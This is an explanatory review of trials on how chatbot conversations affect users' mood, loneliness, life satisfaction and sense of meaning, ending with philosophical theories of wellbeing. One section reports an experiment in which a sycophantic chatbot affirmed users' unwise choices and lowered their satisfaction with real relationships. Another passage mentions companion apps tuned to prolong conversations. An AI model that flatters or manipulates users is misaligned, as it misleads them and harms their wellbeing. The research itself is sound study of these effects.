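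## What happened to people assigned to talk to chatbots for weeks?

In trials that assign people to use chatbots, participants tend to enjoy the conversations, or feel better just after them, but they aren't happier or less lonely some weeks later. In the largest trial, they ended up worse off. Feelings during use are therefore a poor guide to later wellbeing. It is much less clear whether chatbots can raise affect while lowering life satisfaction, or the reverse, because only the largest trial reports effects on both.

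### Friendlier models in the UK

The most detailed evidence on how people feel just after a conversation comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, recruited 2,028 adults who matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Participants talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

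The chatbots differed in how much they behaved like a friend. The researchers controlled this with a steering vector, a set of numbers they added to the model's internal activity while it wrote. Adding the vector made the model warmer, funnier and more likely to claim feelings of its own, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. They used five strengths, from −1 to +1.

A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler than steering the model, but participants could have overridden it by asking the model to change its manner. When the researchers simulated such requests mid-conversation, models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point friendliness scale, while steered models barely changed.

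The researchers also randomly assigned half the participants to discuss their personal lives and half to debate British government policy. The first group rated their mood before and after each conversation. After adjusting for mood beforehand, they rated their mood 2.53 points higher on a 100-point scale after talking to a relationship-seeking model (one with a positive strength) than after talking to a relationship-avoiding one.

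This advantage faded over a month. Mood after conversations with relationship-seeking models fell by 0.12 points per session, compared with 0.04 for the colder models. If both declines were steady, the gap narrowed from about 3.3 points in the first session to 1.8 in the twentieth.

To find out whether better moods led to broader improvements in wellbeing, the researchers gave people four questionnaires before and after the month: the WHO-5, a loneliness scale, a social connection scale, and a four-question screen for depression and anxiety. They combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health.

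Emotional health was the same with relationship-seeking models as with colder ones (a difference of 0.00 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05). Social health was 0.04 SD higher with relationship-seeking models, but the interval, from −0.02 to 0.10, includes zero. The emotional health result is more informative than most findings of no effect because its narrow interval makes a difference of more than 0.05 SD in either direction unlikely. Everyone in this comparison used a chatbot, so it doesn't show whether using either kind was better than using none.

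The topic of conversation made a small difference. People who discussed their personal lives ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than people who debated policy. The policy debaters also ended up with better emotional health than a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one session, while those who discussed their personal lives ended up about the same as that group. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the personal conversations did no direct harm but took up time that people could have spent on something better for them. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one session or a month of sessions, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

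The WHO-5 mostly measures mood and energy, so researchers can use the trial to compare affect during sessions with later affect and psychosocial health. The trial had no questions about life satisfaction or meaning.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to seek it out). The two usually go together, but gamblers can feel driven to play slot machines they no longer enjoy.

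Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each conversation how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. At first, people rated relationship-seeking models 11 points higher than the others for engagement on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people tired of these models and partly because they warmed to the colder ones. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed at any stage.

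Moderately friendly models, at a strength of about +0.5, were the most appealing, and the friendliest put some people off. When the researchers scored 100 models from various companies the same way, the typical model released in 2025 got about +0.28.

The researchers measured wanting by asking people each week how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. Relationship-seeking models raised this sadness by 6 points out of 100, and it grew over the month. About 23% of participants came to like their chatbot less while growing sadder to leave it. Kirk and colleagues call this a sign of dependency and estimate one additional case for every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. There was one additional case for every 11 people who had a relationship-seeking model and discussed their personal lives, compared with people who had neither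 that kind of model nor personal conversations.

Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access altogether, so the result may make the chatbots look more addictive than they were. Someone who felt nothing for three weeks and a little regret at the end would count as wanting the chatbot more, even though people feel the same regret when a holiday or an evening class ends.

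Two other results are harder to explain this way. People who spent the month with a relationship-seeking model were more likely to say they would seek AI companionship, by about 6 points out of 100. A single session had no clear effect on this a month later. Their sense that the chatbot understood them also declined over the month, though one would expect it to grow in a deepening friendship.

Counting return visits comes closer to measuring how much people want to use a chatbot than how much they like using it. Visits could stay steady while people enjoy the chatbot less each week. Ratings from first conversations are also misleading, because people find friendly models most appealing at first.

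### A month of daily personal conversations in France

In their trial, Fréget and colleagues asked half of 12,365 French adults to have at least one conversation a day with an AI tool about their personal lives for 28 days, while a comparison group carried on as usual. Those asked to talk to an AI could choose any tool and discuss their day, feelings, goals or worries as briefly as they liked. Both groups recorded daily whether they had talked to an AI about personal matters.

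Besides the fall in life satisfaction and the rise in depressive affect, people in the conversation group became lonelier and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov reports that they also spent less time in person with friends and family.

For "depressive affect", people answering the trial's *Questionnaire* rated how depressed they had felt the previous day on a scale from 0 to 10. This measures affect over a whole day and is not a clinical screen. Life satisfaction was measured with the usual 0–10 question.

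The contrast with the pleasant conversations is less certain than it sounds, because nobody rated the conversations as they happened. In the final survey, people who had talked to an AI about personal matters rated those conversations from 0 (very unpleasant) to 10 (very pleasant). Each rating relies on memory of up to 28 conversations and may depend heavily on the best and the most recent, so it is only a rough substitute for measuring how people felt during the conversations.

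The conversation group also gave higher pleasantness ratings than the comparison group, but that isn't a fair randomised comparison. People in the comparison group could answer only if they had chosen to have personal conversations with an AI, so the ratings come from people who followed an instruction in one group and people who sought out a chatbot in the other.

The paper's abstract reports the direction of each effect but not its size. If all 12,365 people completed both surveys, a difference of about 0.035 SD would be statistically significant, even without adjusting for earlier answers. On a life satisfaction scale with an SD of 2 points, that is 0.07 points. The finding is good evidence that life satisfaction fell, but the fall could have been slight.

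The trial compares everyone who received the instruction with everyone who didn't, so the effect on people who changed their habits would be larger than the average effect. If the instruction changed the behaviour of 60% of the group and had no effect on the rest, an average fall of 0.06 SD would mean a fall of 0.10 SD among those who changed.

The order of the questions could also account for part of the fall in life satisfaction. In the first survey, people answered the life satisfaction question before any questions about AI. In the second, they answered the AI questions first, including how often they had turned to an AI for company when nobody else was available and whether it had taken their side in conflicts with people close to them. The conversation group had more such conversations to recall. Question order is a less convincing explanation for the extra dinners eaten alone, because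 people were counting meals over the past week.

Before the trial, Fréget and colleagues set out opposing predictions. Talking to an AI might help people put their worries into words and give them the confidence to see friends, or it might encourage them to dwell on their problems and take up time they would have spent with other people. The results fit the pessimistic predictions, but they don't show what caused the harm. Eating alone could have made people feel low, or they could have stayed at home because they already felt low. The researchers never saw the conversations, so they couldn't check whether people had used them to dwell on their problems.

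### Texting a chatbot, a stranger or nobody

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia compared a chatbot with a human texting partner. Their two-week trial, published as *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, involved 296 students in their first semester. One group texted "Sam", a chatbot the researchers had designed to listen, validate feelings and check in. Another group texted a first-year student they didn't know, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

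Chatting with the chatbot Sam reduced negative mood more than journaling did, and about as much as texting a person, according to PsyPost. By day 15, however, only the students who had texted a person were less lonely. An evaluator who measured only mood after each session would have rated the chatbot about as highly as the human partner and missed the difference in loneliness.

UBC News reports that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to show empathy in return to a person. Li suggests that looking after someone else may reduce loneliness as much as receiving care does. The trial didn't test this explanation, and there are simpler ones. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the human pairs had met briefly face to face beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations.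 A fellow student can also provide company in person, such as in lectures.

With about 100 students in each group, the trial would usually miss effects smaller than about 0.4 SD, so Sam could have made students slightly more or less lonely without the researchers noticing. The researchers say the study doesn't show that chatbots are harmful. Dunn says students have plenty of chances to meet people, so a chatbot might do more for isolated older adults. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older people used a chatbot and reported less loneliness, but without a comparison group, a fall over time is weak evidence that the chatbot helped.

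### Heavier users in the MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 people to one of nine ways of using a chatbot for four weeks. Each person typed, talked to a neutral voice or talked to an engaging voice, and discussed personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

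None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on the four main outcomes, which didn't include affect, life satisfaction or meaning. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse results, whatever their condition. The study had no group without a chatbot.

The finding about heavier users is a correlation, because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic but participants decided how long to talk. Lonely people may have talked more, rather than becoming lonelier by talking. PsyPost describes a survey designed to separate these possibilities, which asked 2,149 adults in four countries about their loneliness and their social use of chatbots at up to four points over a year. The results suggest that turning to a chatbot when lonely may make loneliness worse. Following people over time helps to show which came first, but something else, such as a divorce, could still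 lead to both more chatbot use and more loneliness later.

### Why other experiments found less loneliness

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reached a much more favourable conclusion. One 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot significantly reduced people's loneliness, by about as much as talking to another person did. Knowledge at Wharton reports that a helpful but unempathetic version reduced loneliness only slightly, and that a deliberately useless one had no effect. In another experiment, people who talked to a chatbot every day for a week also felt less lonely.

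Participants expected little benefit from an AI companion, according to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school's summary of the research. Their low expectations make these results harder to dismiss as wishful thinking.

The longer UBC trial found no such benefit, but its extra week is probably not the main reason. In the UK trial, the mood advantage of relationship-seeking models started at about 3.3 points and shrank by about 0.08 points per session. If relief from loneliness faded at a similar rate, seven more sessions would remove only about a sixth of it.

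The choice of comparison group doesn't explain the difference in results either. De Freitas and colleagues found that a companion relieved loneliness more than journaling did, while the UBC researchers found no difference between their chatbot and journaling.

The choice and timing of measures seem more important. De Freitas and colleagues asked how lonely people felt after a conversation, or from day to day while the conversations continued. The UBC students answered more general questions, such as whether they lacked companionship, after the two weeks were over. Their moods did improve just after chatting, which is the same kind of short-term relief that De Freitas and colleagues found. But their answers after the two weeks showed no improvement, even though both measures involved the same students, chatbot and comparison group.

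*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. Overall, Replika had no significant effect on their loneliness or social health. Like the UBC trial, this one was too small to rule out modest effects.

Differences in comparison groups and size may help explain why Fréget and colleagues found harm when these two trials found no clear effect. Word games and journaling take time too, so if a chatbot does harm by using up part of the evening, comparing it with another solitary activity hides some of that harm. The French comparison group could spend the time however they liked. The French trial was also about 40 times as large as the UBC one, and could detect effects that the smaller trials would almost certainly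 miss.

### Flattering and personalised models

A later experiment comes closest to a reversal. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to one of three chatbots or to none. One chatbot affirmed whatever users thought, a neutral one offered several perspectives, and the third challenged users. People in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks.

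People assigned to the flattering chatbot reported feeling better after their conversations and more understood by the chatbot. But they ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral chatbot (a difference of 0.20 SD). They didn't spend less time with other people or feel significantly less understood by them.

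Their standard of comparison may have changed instead. People who used the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI, compared with 0.13 points for those who used the flattering one. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that the smaller gap explains about 41% of the fall in social satisfaction. This estimate is tentative because they didn't randomly assign the size of the gap, so something else could have affected both the gap and social satisfaction.

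Flattery had no detectable effect on people's general affective wellbeing compared with the other chatbots, although their feelings after the conversations improved and their satisfaction with their social life fell. The researchers had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so that result needs to be replicated. They had also chosen dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. Flattery is most likely to cause trouble in such cases.

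In a separate experiment with 500 people, 54.6% chose the flattering chatbot after trying all three briefly. Letting users pick would have given most of them the version that lowered social satisfaction in the longer trial.

Personalisation has had weaker effects so far. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had a summary of the user's answers to a long survey, and some had neither. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it changed more with repeated use than with personalisation. In the UK trial, a chatbot with a memory likewise had no measurable benefit for emotional or social health over four weeks. We can infer little from these results about assistants that have had access to someone's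 email and calendar for years.

### Giving up AI for two weeks

Researchers have also paid people to stop using chatbots, as the Facebook trials did with social media. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked AI assistants for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other.

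Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the other group, by 0.10 SD, and met more people in person. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from an AI. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. But Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on people's emotional state or on a broader measure of psychological wellbeing. They had chosen the sample size to detect effects of 0.3 SD, so they could easily have missed smaller changes in mood.

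More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%). This could bias the comparison, but the estimates were similar after the researchers corrected for it.

The benefit of stopping didn't depend on how many minutes a day people had been using AI. This fits poorly with interpreting the MIT and OpenAI result to mean that each extra hour does damage. The benefit was larger among people with older ChatGPT accounts, perhaps because they had built more of their routines around ChatGPT.

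### Which measures conflict with which

The table compares people assigned to the first-named chatbot or task with the group in the second column. "Not reported" means the trial has no published result for that kind of measure.

| Trial | Compared with | During or just after use | Later feelings | Later judgements of life | Loneliness and social contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, relationship-seeking models | Relationship-avoiding models | Better mood | No difference | Not reported | No clear difference |
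| France, daily personal conversations | Usual habits | Remembered as pleasant | More depressed | Lower life satisfaction | Lonelier, more dinners alone |
| UBC, supportive chatbot | Journaling | Less negative mood | Not reported | Not reported | No clear difference |
| MIT and OpenAI, voice and topic | Each other | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | No clear difference |
| US, flattering model | Neutral model | Felt better | No clear difference | Less satisfied with social life | Same time with others |
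| US, two weeks without AI | One day without AI | Does not apply | No clear difference | Not reported | Less lonely, more contact |

In the UK and UBC trials, one measure improved while the others showed no clear change, so neither found a reversal. In the French trial, how people remembered the conversations conflicted with how they felt on an ordinary day. Both are measures of affect, so the conflict would exist even without a life-satisfaction measure.

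The experiment on flattery gives the best evidence that a chatbot can improve one measure while worsening another, because random assignment produced both the better feelings after conversations and the lower satisfaction with social life. But social life is only one part of how people judge their lives as a whole, so overall life satisfaction might have fallen less, or not at all.

None of these trials found that affect over the whole day and life satisfaction moved in opposite directions. Only the French trial could have found this, and there both worsened. The claim that a chatbot can make its users feel good but leave them less satisfied with their lives has support only if "feel good" means during the conversations.

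### Chosen use, expectations and time

Most people who talk to a chatbot choose to, but participants in these trials did it because researchers asked. Having to discuss your feelings with a machine every day for four weeks could become a chore. The French group included people who had never used such a tool, and the researchers offered them an instruction video. If reluctant users suffer, the average could show harm even when the product benefits the people who would choose to use it.

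The experiment by Zhao and colleagues partly answers this objection, since its participants were already regular users. Giving up AI reduced their loneliness, which fits the French result. But the experiment doesn't confirm the French results for mood or life satisfaction, and most participants used AI for work and information, not company. It also excluded anyone who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week, so it probably left out the people who valued AI most.

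Participants also know whether they have a chatbot, so their expectations may affect their answers. Someone who has read that chatbots make people lonely may notice lonely evenings more during the trial. This could exaggerate the harm in the French results, or hide some of it if people expected to benefit. Expectations are more likely to distort answers about mood and life satisfaction than a count of dinners eaten alone.

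Comparing one chatbot with another largely avoids the problem of participants' expectations. In the experiment on flattery, participants didn't know which version they had, so their expectations can't easily explain the differences between the groups. But such a trial has no group without a chatbot, and in trials that do have one, people know which group they are in. A finding is therefore most convincing when both designs support it, and both found no lasting improvement in mood.

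The trials were also short, and a longer one could find smaller or larger effects. People might get used to a chatbot and recover their previous life satisfaction, or lose interest once the novelty wore off. Or small losses of social contact could add up until friends stopped calling. Longer-term ChatGPT users benefited more from stopping, which suggests that the harm builds up over time, but they may differ from newer users in other ways.

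Observational studies can cover more time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, more than once about their loneliness and life satisfaction. It linked continued AI companionship to lower wellbeing, and attributed this to less contact with other people. But people whose friendships were already fading may have been more likely to continue their AI companionship, and only a longer randomised trial could rule that out.

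## Do AI products change users' sense of meaning?

Meaning is the least studied of the three measures. No large trial in which people talked to a chatbot over several weeks has a published result for it. The year-long survey of Character.AI users in *Living with AI Companions* had six wellbeing questions, covering life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support, but not purpose. Researchers have studied meaning mainly among users of chatbots that guide people through psychological exercises. Studies of companion apps, work and education have more often measured related things, such as motivation or a sense of competence.

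### Exercises led by a chatbot

The most favourable result comes from a 2025 preprint by Schöne, Salecha and colleagues. *Structured AI Dialogues Can Increase Happiness and Meaning in Life* compared four chatbots with a neutral control chatbot in an experiment with 2,922 people. The first had people relive a good moment in detail (savouring), and the second had them thank a friend or relative. The third asked which people, roles and commitments gave them purpose. The fourth helped them retell their life as a hero's journey, a story of challenges, strengths and next steps.

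All four improved affect, meaning and life satisfaction compared with the control chatbot, and reduced anxiety and depressed mood. There was no sign of a reversal.

The paper's abstract gives no effect sizes. If the five groups were equal in size, each had about 584 people, and a difference between two of them would need to be at least about 0.11 SD to be statistically significant. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would lower that threshold. The gains were therefore probably not tiny, but they may have been brief, since the researchers measured them only once, as Cachia, Zhao and colleagues note in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026).

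Because the control group also talked to a chatbot, the novelty of chatting can't explain the gains. But the exercises may have affected the answers only by reminding people of their family or their choir just before they rated how meaningful their lives were. Asking again a week later would show whether more than those immediate answers had changed. Schöne and colleagues warn that their results don't extend to all emotional support from AI, and most people who chat to an AI about their day aren't doing a structured exercise.

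The programme of the Association for Psychological Science's 2026 convention lists a talk on the experiment by Schoene, Lyubomirsky and colleagues (2026) as withdrawn, without giving a reason. The withdrawal alone doesn't make the result less trustworthy, because speakers cancel over illness or travel costs as well as doubts about their data, and withdrawing a talk doesn't retract a paper. The talk's summary describes the same findings, though with 2,936 participants, and Stanford University's *Well-Being Chatbots* page presents them alongside demonstrations of the four chatbots. The lack of any follow-up to the experiment is a much better reason for caution.

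### Six weeks with the Flourish app

In a longer study, Cachia and colleagues randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges in autumn 2024 either to use an app called Flourish or to join a waiting list. The app's chatbot, Sunnie, asks users how they feel, discusses it with them and suggests something to do, often with other people, such as complimenting someone. The researchers asked those given the app to use it at least two days a week, and 43% did so throughout the six weeks.

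The table shows how average scores changed between the start and the sixth week. A fall in loneliness or negative affect is an improvement.

| Outcome (range of scores) | App group | Waiting list | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive affect (0–36) | +0.45 | −1.27 | Yes |
| Negative affect (0–36) | −0.55 | −0.50 | No |
| Loneliness (3–9) | −0.48 | −0.20 | Yes |
| Belonging on campus (0–10) | +0.47 | +0.07 | Yes |
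| Closeness to the university (1–7) | +0.27 | +0.07 | No |
| Resilience (6–30) | +0.64 | −0.31 | Yes |
| Mindfulness (0–30) | −0.24 | −1.74 | Yes |
| Flourishing (8–56) | +0.33 | −0.63 | Yes |

Depression, anxiety, stress and students' confidence in their academic work showed no significant effect. The trial had no separate question about life satisfaction.

Flourishing is the closest of these outcomes to meaning, but only one of the scale's eight statements is about leading a purposeful and meaningful life. Changes in the total score differed by 0.96 points (about 0.15 SD) between the two groups, and two-thirds of that difference came from a decline in scores among students on the waiting list. Readers can't tell from the total whether the statement about purpose contributed to the difference.

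The six positive results are also weaker evidence than they appear. All six had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, where a p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the app did nothing. With twelve outcomes, a strict correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below about 0.004, which none of the six meets. Still, chance alone would usually produce at most one false positive among twelve tests. The app probably did some good, at least compared with a waiting list, but students knew which group they were in, and this may have affected their answers.

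Julie Cachia and Xuan Zhao, two of the authors, work for Flourish Science, which developed the app, and sit on its board. A third author, Julian De Freitas, advises the company and owns shares in it; he also led the experiments in which chatbots relieved loneliness. The three authors without such ties ran recruitment and data collection. The team registered its hypotheses in advance and published its data, so sceptics can check the analysis.

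### Companion apps

Sunnie encourages users to spend time with other people, whereas a companion app provides company itself. In experiments by Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria, students gave higher ratings of psychological wellbeing, which included life purpose, for an emotionally intelligent chatbot than for a blander one, but lower ratings of their connection with other people.

But the students never used the chatbots for companionship. Petrova (2026) explains in *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties* that 167 students imagined feeling lonely, read a description of a conversation with one of the two chatbots, and rated how they expected to feel afterwards. In a second experiment with 350 students, some imagined the chatbot sitting beside them through augmented reality, which overlays digital images on the real world,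 and this enlarged both effects. The article's headline goes far beyond what experiments based on imagined use can support.

People are often poor at predicting their own feelings, as the study of academics denied tenure showed, so the experiments are better evidence of what students believe about companion chatbots than of how the chatbots affect them. The wellbeing score also combines purpose with happiness and self-esteem, so it could have changed without any change in purpose.

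Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, studied real users. They identified 3,451 people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" on a Reddit forum about the app, and collected their posts from the year before and the year after they first joined in discussions about it. One comparison group discussed the voice assistants Alexa and Google Assistant, and the other posted about films or cute animals. After matching similar people across the groups, the researchers estimated the effect of Replika as:

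effect = (Replika users after − Replika users before) − (comparison users after − comparison users before)

Replika users came to express more emotion and grief and to write more about other people. Their language also showed more signs of loneliness and suicidal thoughts.

Comparing each group's posts with its earlier ones removes lasting differences between the groups, such as Replika users having always been lonelier, but not the effect of something that happened around the time a person joined the forum. For example, a bereavement could lead someone both to download Replika and to write about grief and loneliness. People may also have used the app for months before they posted about it. The study gives good reason to watch for harm, but no one in it was asked how meaningful their life was, and we can't infer that from their posts.

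Even when surveys ask about meaning, it is hard to tell whether using AI affected people's sense of meaning or the reverse. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026), people who thought AI could think and plan were more inclined to see it as a companion that could help them grow, and this link was stronger among those who already found their lives meaningful. If companion-app users turned out to find their lives more meaningful than other people do, that difference might have existed before they installed the app.

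### Work, study and creative projects

AI may affect people's sense of meaning more by changing what they do all day than by talking to them about meaning. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 people. Participants did tasks such as writing a Facebook post or a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and worked alone on the second, while others worked alone on both.

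ChatGPT improved the first piece of work, but the gains did not consistently carry over to the second, according to *The generative paradox* (2026). Fortune (2025) reports that intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in a task for its own sake, fell 11% and boredom rose 20%. Yet Dataconomy (2025) reports that people felt more in control once they no longer had the AI. Giving up the tool therefore appears to have made work less enjoyable but increased autonomy, which is part of eudaimonia, or living well.

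That conflict is very short-lived and concerns single tasks rather than people's lives. It also doesn't show that working with AI is dull. Writing an email without AI may feel tedious mainly because the last one, written with it, took half the effort, and someone who always has the tool would never notice the contrast.

In *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) asked about the assisted work itself. In their first two studies, 451 American and British adults each recalled one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. The British participants rated their positive affect at 5.47 out of 7 for the solo work and 4.56 for the assisted work. They also gave the assisted work lower ratings for how much it reflected who they were (4.15, against 5.43 for the solo work) and for their intrinsic motivation (4.21, against 4.81).

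But participants chose when to use AI, and they may have used it for projects they already cared less about, which would explain the difference. Once the researchers accounted for how much effort people thought each work had taken, the gap in intrinsic motivation disappeared, while the gaps in positive affect and self-expression remained. The lower motivation may therefore come from doing less of the work, regardless of whether AI or something else does the rest.

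How much an AI takes over also seems to matter in office work. In a small experiment in *The New Social Image* (2026), people scored lower on a standard survey of how motivating a job is when an AI colleague was more competent, and lower again when it took the initiative. The survey covers whether a task feels significant and whether a person completes a distinct piece of work. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites research in which employees found their work more meaningful when they took part in decisions and remained accountable for the results. An assistant that does more of the job well could therefore score better on performance measures while making its user's work feel less meaningful.

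Research on students is more positive. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews and experiments in which AI raised students' motivation. *The impact of generative AI on academic development of Chinese students* (2026) reports a survey of humanities and social science students in which 65% said that AI had increased their motivation to learn and 13% said that it had reduced it. These results may differ from Wu and colleagues' partly because the surveyed students still had the AI, while Wu's participants had just lost it. Another explanation, suggested by *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026), is that motivation suffers when students hand over the planning and checking of their work. Asking AI to explain a theorem, for example, leaves the planning and checking to the student.

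People can also feel more competent than they are. *The generative paradox* describes two studies of logical reasoning with 698 people, in which AI help made answers more accurate but people substantially overestimated how well they had done. In a field experiment with maths students, unrestricted access to AI improved their work while they had it but lowered their scores when they were tested without it. An AI tutor with safeguards designed by teachers largely avoided this loss. An evaluator who asked only whether students felt capable could have missed the lower scores.

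### Can a sense of meaning be mistaken?

Nobody can set a comparable test for meaning, yet it seems open to a similar error. Unlike pleasure, a sense of meaning often depends on beliefs about the world, such as that a friend relies on you or that your work helps somebody. A companion app that writes "I missed you today" can make a user feel needed. If the program missed nobody, as most people assume, the user's feeling is real but rests on a false belief.

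Some philosophers would say that such a user's life is less meaningful than it seems to them. Susan Wolf argues that meaning requires loving something that is worth loving, so a person can be wrong about having it. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, and argued that most would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had done them. Similarly, *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) mentions scholars who object to romantic relationships with chatbots because these relationships are inherently artificial.

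Defenders of self-report reply that critics misdescribe what users believe. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) describes bonds with AI as "valid subjective experiences" rather than errors produced by a simulation. In its analysis of 467 people who used AI socially, deep companionship did not require users to think that the AI had a mind. Yuan and colleagues paraphrase a post in which a Replika user called conversations with the app "real to me, even if not tangible". People also find meaning in reading novels and tending graves without expecting the characters or the dead to respond.

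This answer works for users who know what they are talking to and value what the conversations bring out in them, because they are not mistaken. It works less well for someone who ticks "disagree" on a survey item saying the app has feelings, but cancels a weekend away because the app would be lonely. A questionnaire about AI minds may not pick up the beliefs that people act on. Sahandi and Banks also found that users with closer bonds felt much more cared for, but that closeness was only weakly related to loneliness, so feeling connected to an AI may do little to change a person's wider isolation.

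A second defence is that evaluators shouldn't overrule people about their own lives. They can avoid doing so by reporting a score on a meaning scale as a measure of how users feel. The problem arises when a company turns "users feel more purpose" into "our product gives people's lives more purpose", which is a claim about more than feelings.

Researchers could investigate the difference by explaining plainly to some users how the app produces its affectionate messages, then asking everyone about meaning again some weeks later. If the gain lasted among users who got the explanation, a false belief about the app would be a less likely cause. If it disappeared, the company would have been selling a benefit that depended on users misunderstanding the app, even if the original scores were high.

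## When the measures disagree, which should decide?

If a good trial found that a companion app made its users feel better day to day but less satisfied with their lives, a larger trial wouldn't settle whether the app was good for them. That depends on what wellbeing is, which philosophers have debated for centuries. Their main theories favour different measures, and AI products raise problems for each theory where it is weakest.

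### Pleasure

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, held that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad in the end. He proposed judging a pleasure by its intensity and duration, among other things. Kahneman's sum of moments is a modern version of this idea. For a hedonist, how people feel over the whole day should decide, and life satisfaction matters only if it makes them feel better or shows that they do.

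Other goods seem pointless without pleasure. A promotion that never gave anyone a happy moment, then or later, would be a hollow success. People also feel something during every waking minute, whereas few judge their lives as a whole except when answering a survey.

The standard objection is Nozick's experience machine. If feelings were all that mattered, people's reluctance to plug in would be foolish.

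Hedonists reply that some of this reluctance is a dislike of change. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been living in such a machine all along. When he told them nothing about their real life outside, only about half wanted to leave. That weakens Nozick's argument but doesn't defeat it, since those students wanted to leave without any promise of feeling better, and a hedonist has to call that choice a mistake.

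The wellbeing researcher Mark Fabian makes a different objection in an online discussion of his work. He regards moods as signals that help people figure out how to live, rather than as the goal. For instance, people put up with the burn of a workout because of the place fitness has in their lives. A hedonist could answer that exercise improves mood later, and measuring affect for long enough would show whether it did. The hedonist could say the same about an AI tutor that makes homework harder, but that answer doesn't work for someone who would want to understand calculus even if it never cheered them up.

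### The person's own judgement

In 1996 the philosopher L. W. Sumner argued that people are doing well when they are satisfied with their lives, provided that their judgement is informed and their own. If a woman knows all the facts and finds her life a disappointment, it is hard to accept a theorist's claim that her wellbeing is high. Of the three survey measures, life satisfaction comes closest to Sumner's view, because respondents decide for themselves how much each part of their lives matters.

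The usual worry is that people adapt. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that people in lasting poverty or subjection may learn to want little and then report that they are content. Sumner's proviso deals with this in theory by excluding satisfaction that rests on ignorance or oppression, but the 0–10 question has no such condition. If a user is pleased with a companion app but doesn't know that its makers tuned it to prolong conversations, their score still counts the same as anyone else's.

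Not all adaptation is suspect, though. Fabian distinguishes getting used to something, as he did with losing his hair, from working through it. He recalls an interviewee who described getting over her grief at being unable to have a child and finding another outlet, such as emergency foster parenting. If her satisfaction recovered, it would be odd to dismiss that as an illusion.

The philosopher Dan Haybron argues that even a well-informed person has no single correct level of satisfaction. They might rate their life an 8 when they view it with gratitude and a 6 when they view it with ambition, and neither outlook is a mistake. Someone might even become more satisfied after a serious illness because it taught them to be grateful, although their life got worse by their own priorities.

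Random assignment keeps such differences in outlook from biasing a trial. Fabian also reports that most people he and his colleagues interviewed had sensible ways of judging how their lives were going, although they answered the scale questions very quickly. Haybron's doubt becomes serious again when the product itself changes people's outlook, and chatbots are well placed to do that. A chatbot that has users count their blessings every night could raise their life satisfaction without changing anything else in their lives. A career-coaching chatbot could lower it by making them want more. Sumner's theory at least suggests asking whether users would still endorse their new outlook once they understood how they came to have it.

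### Living well

Aristotle thought that a good life consists in living and acting well, and many later philosophers agree that some things benefit people whether or not they notice. Two people might feel equally loved, one by real friends and the other by people who mock them in private. Most of us would rather be the first person, and not only because the second might find out.

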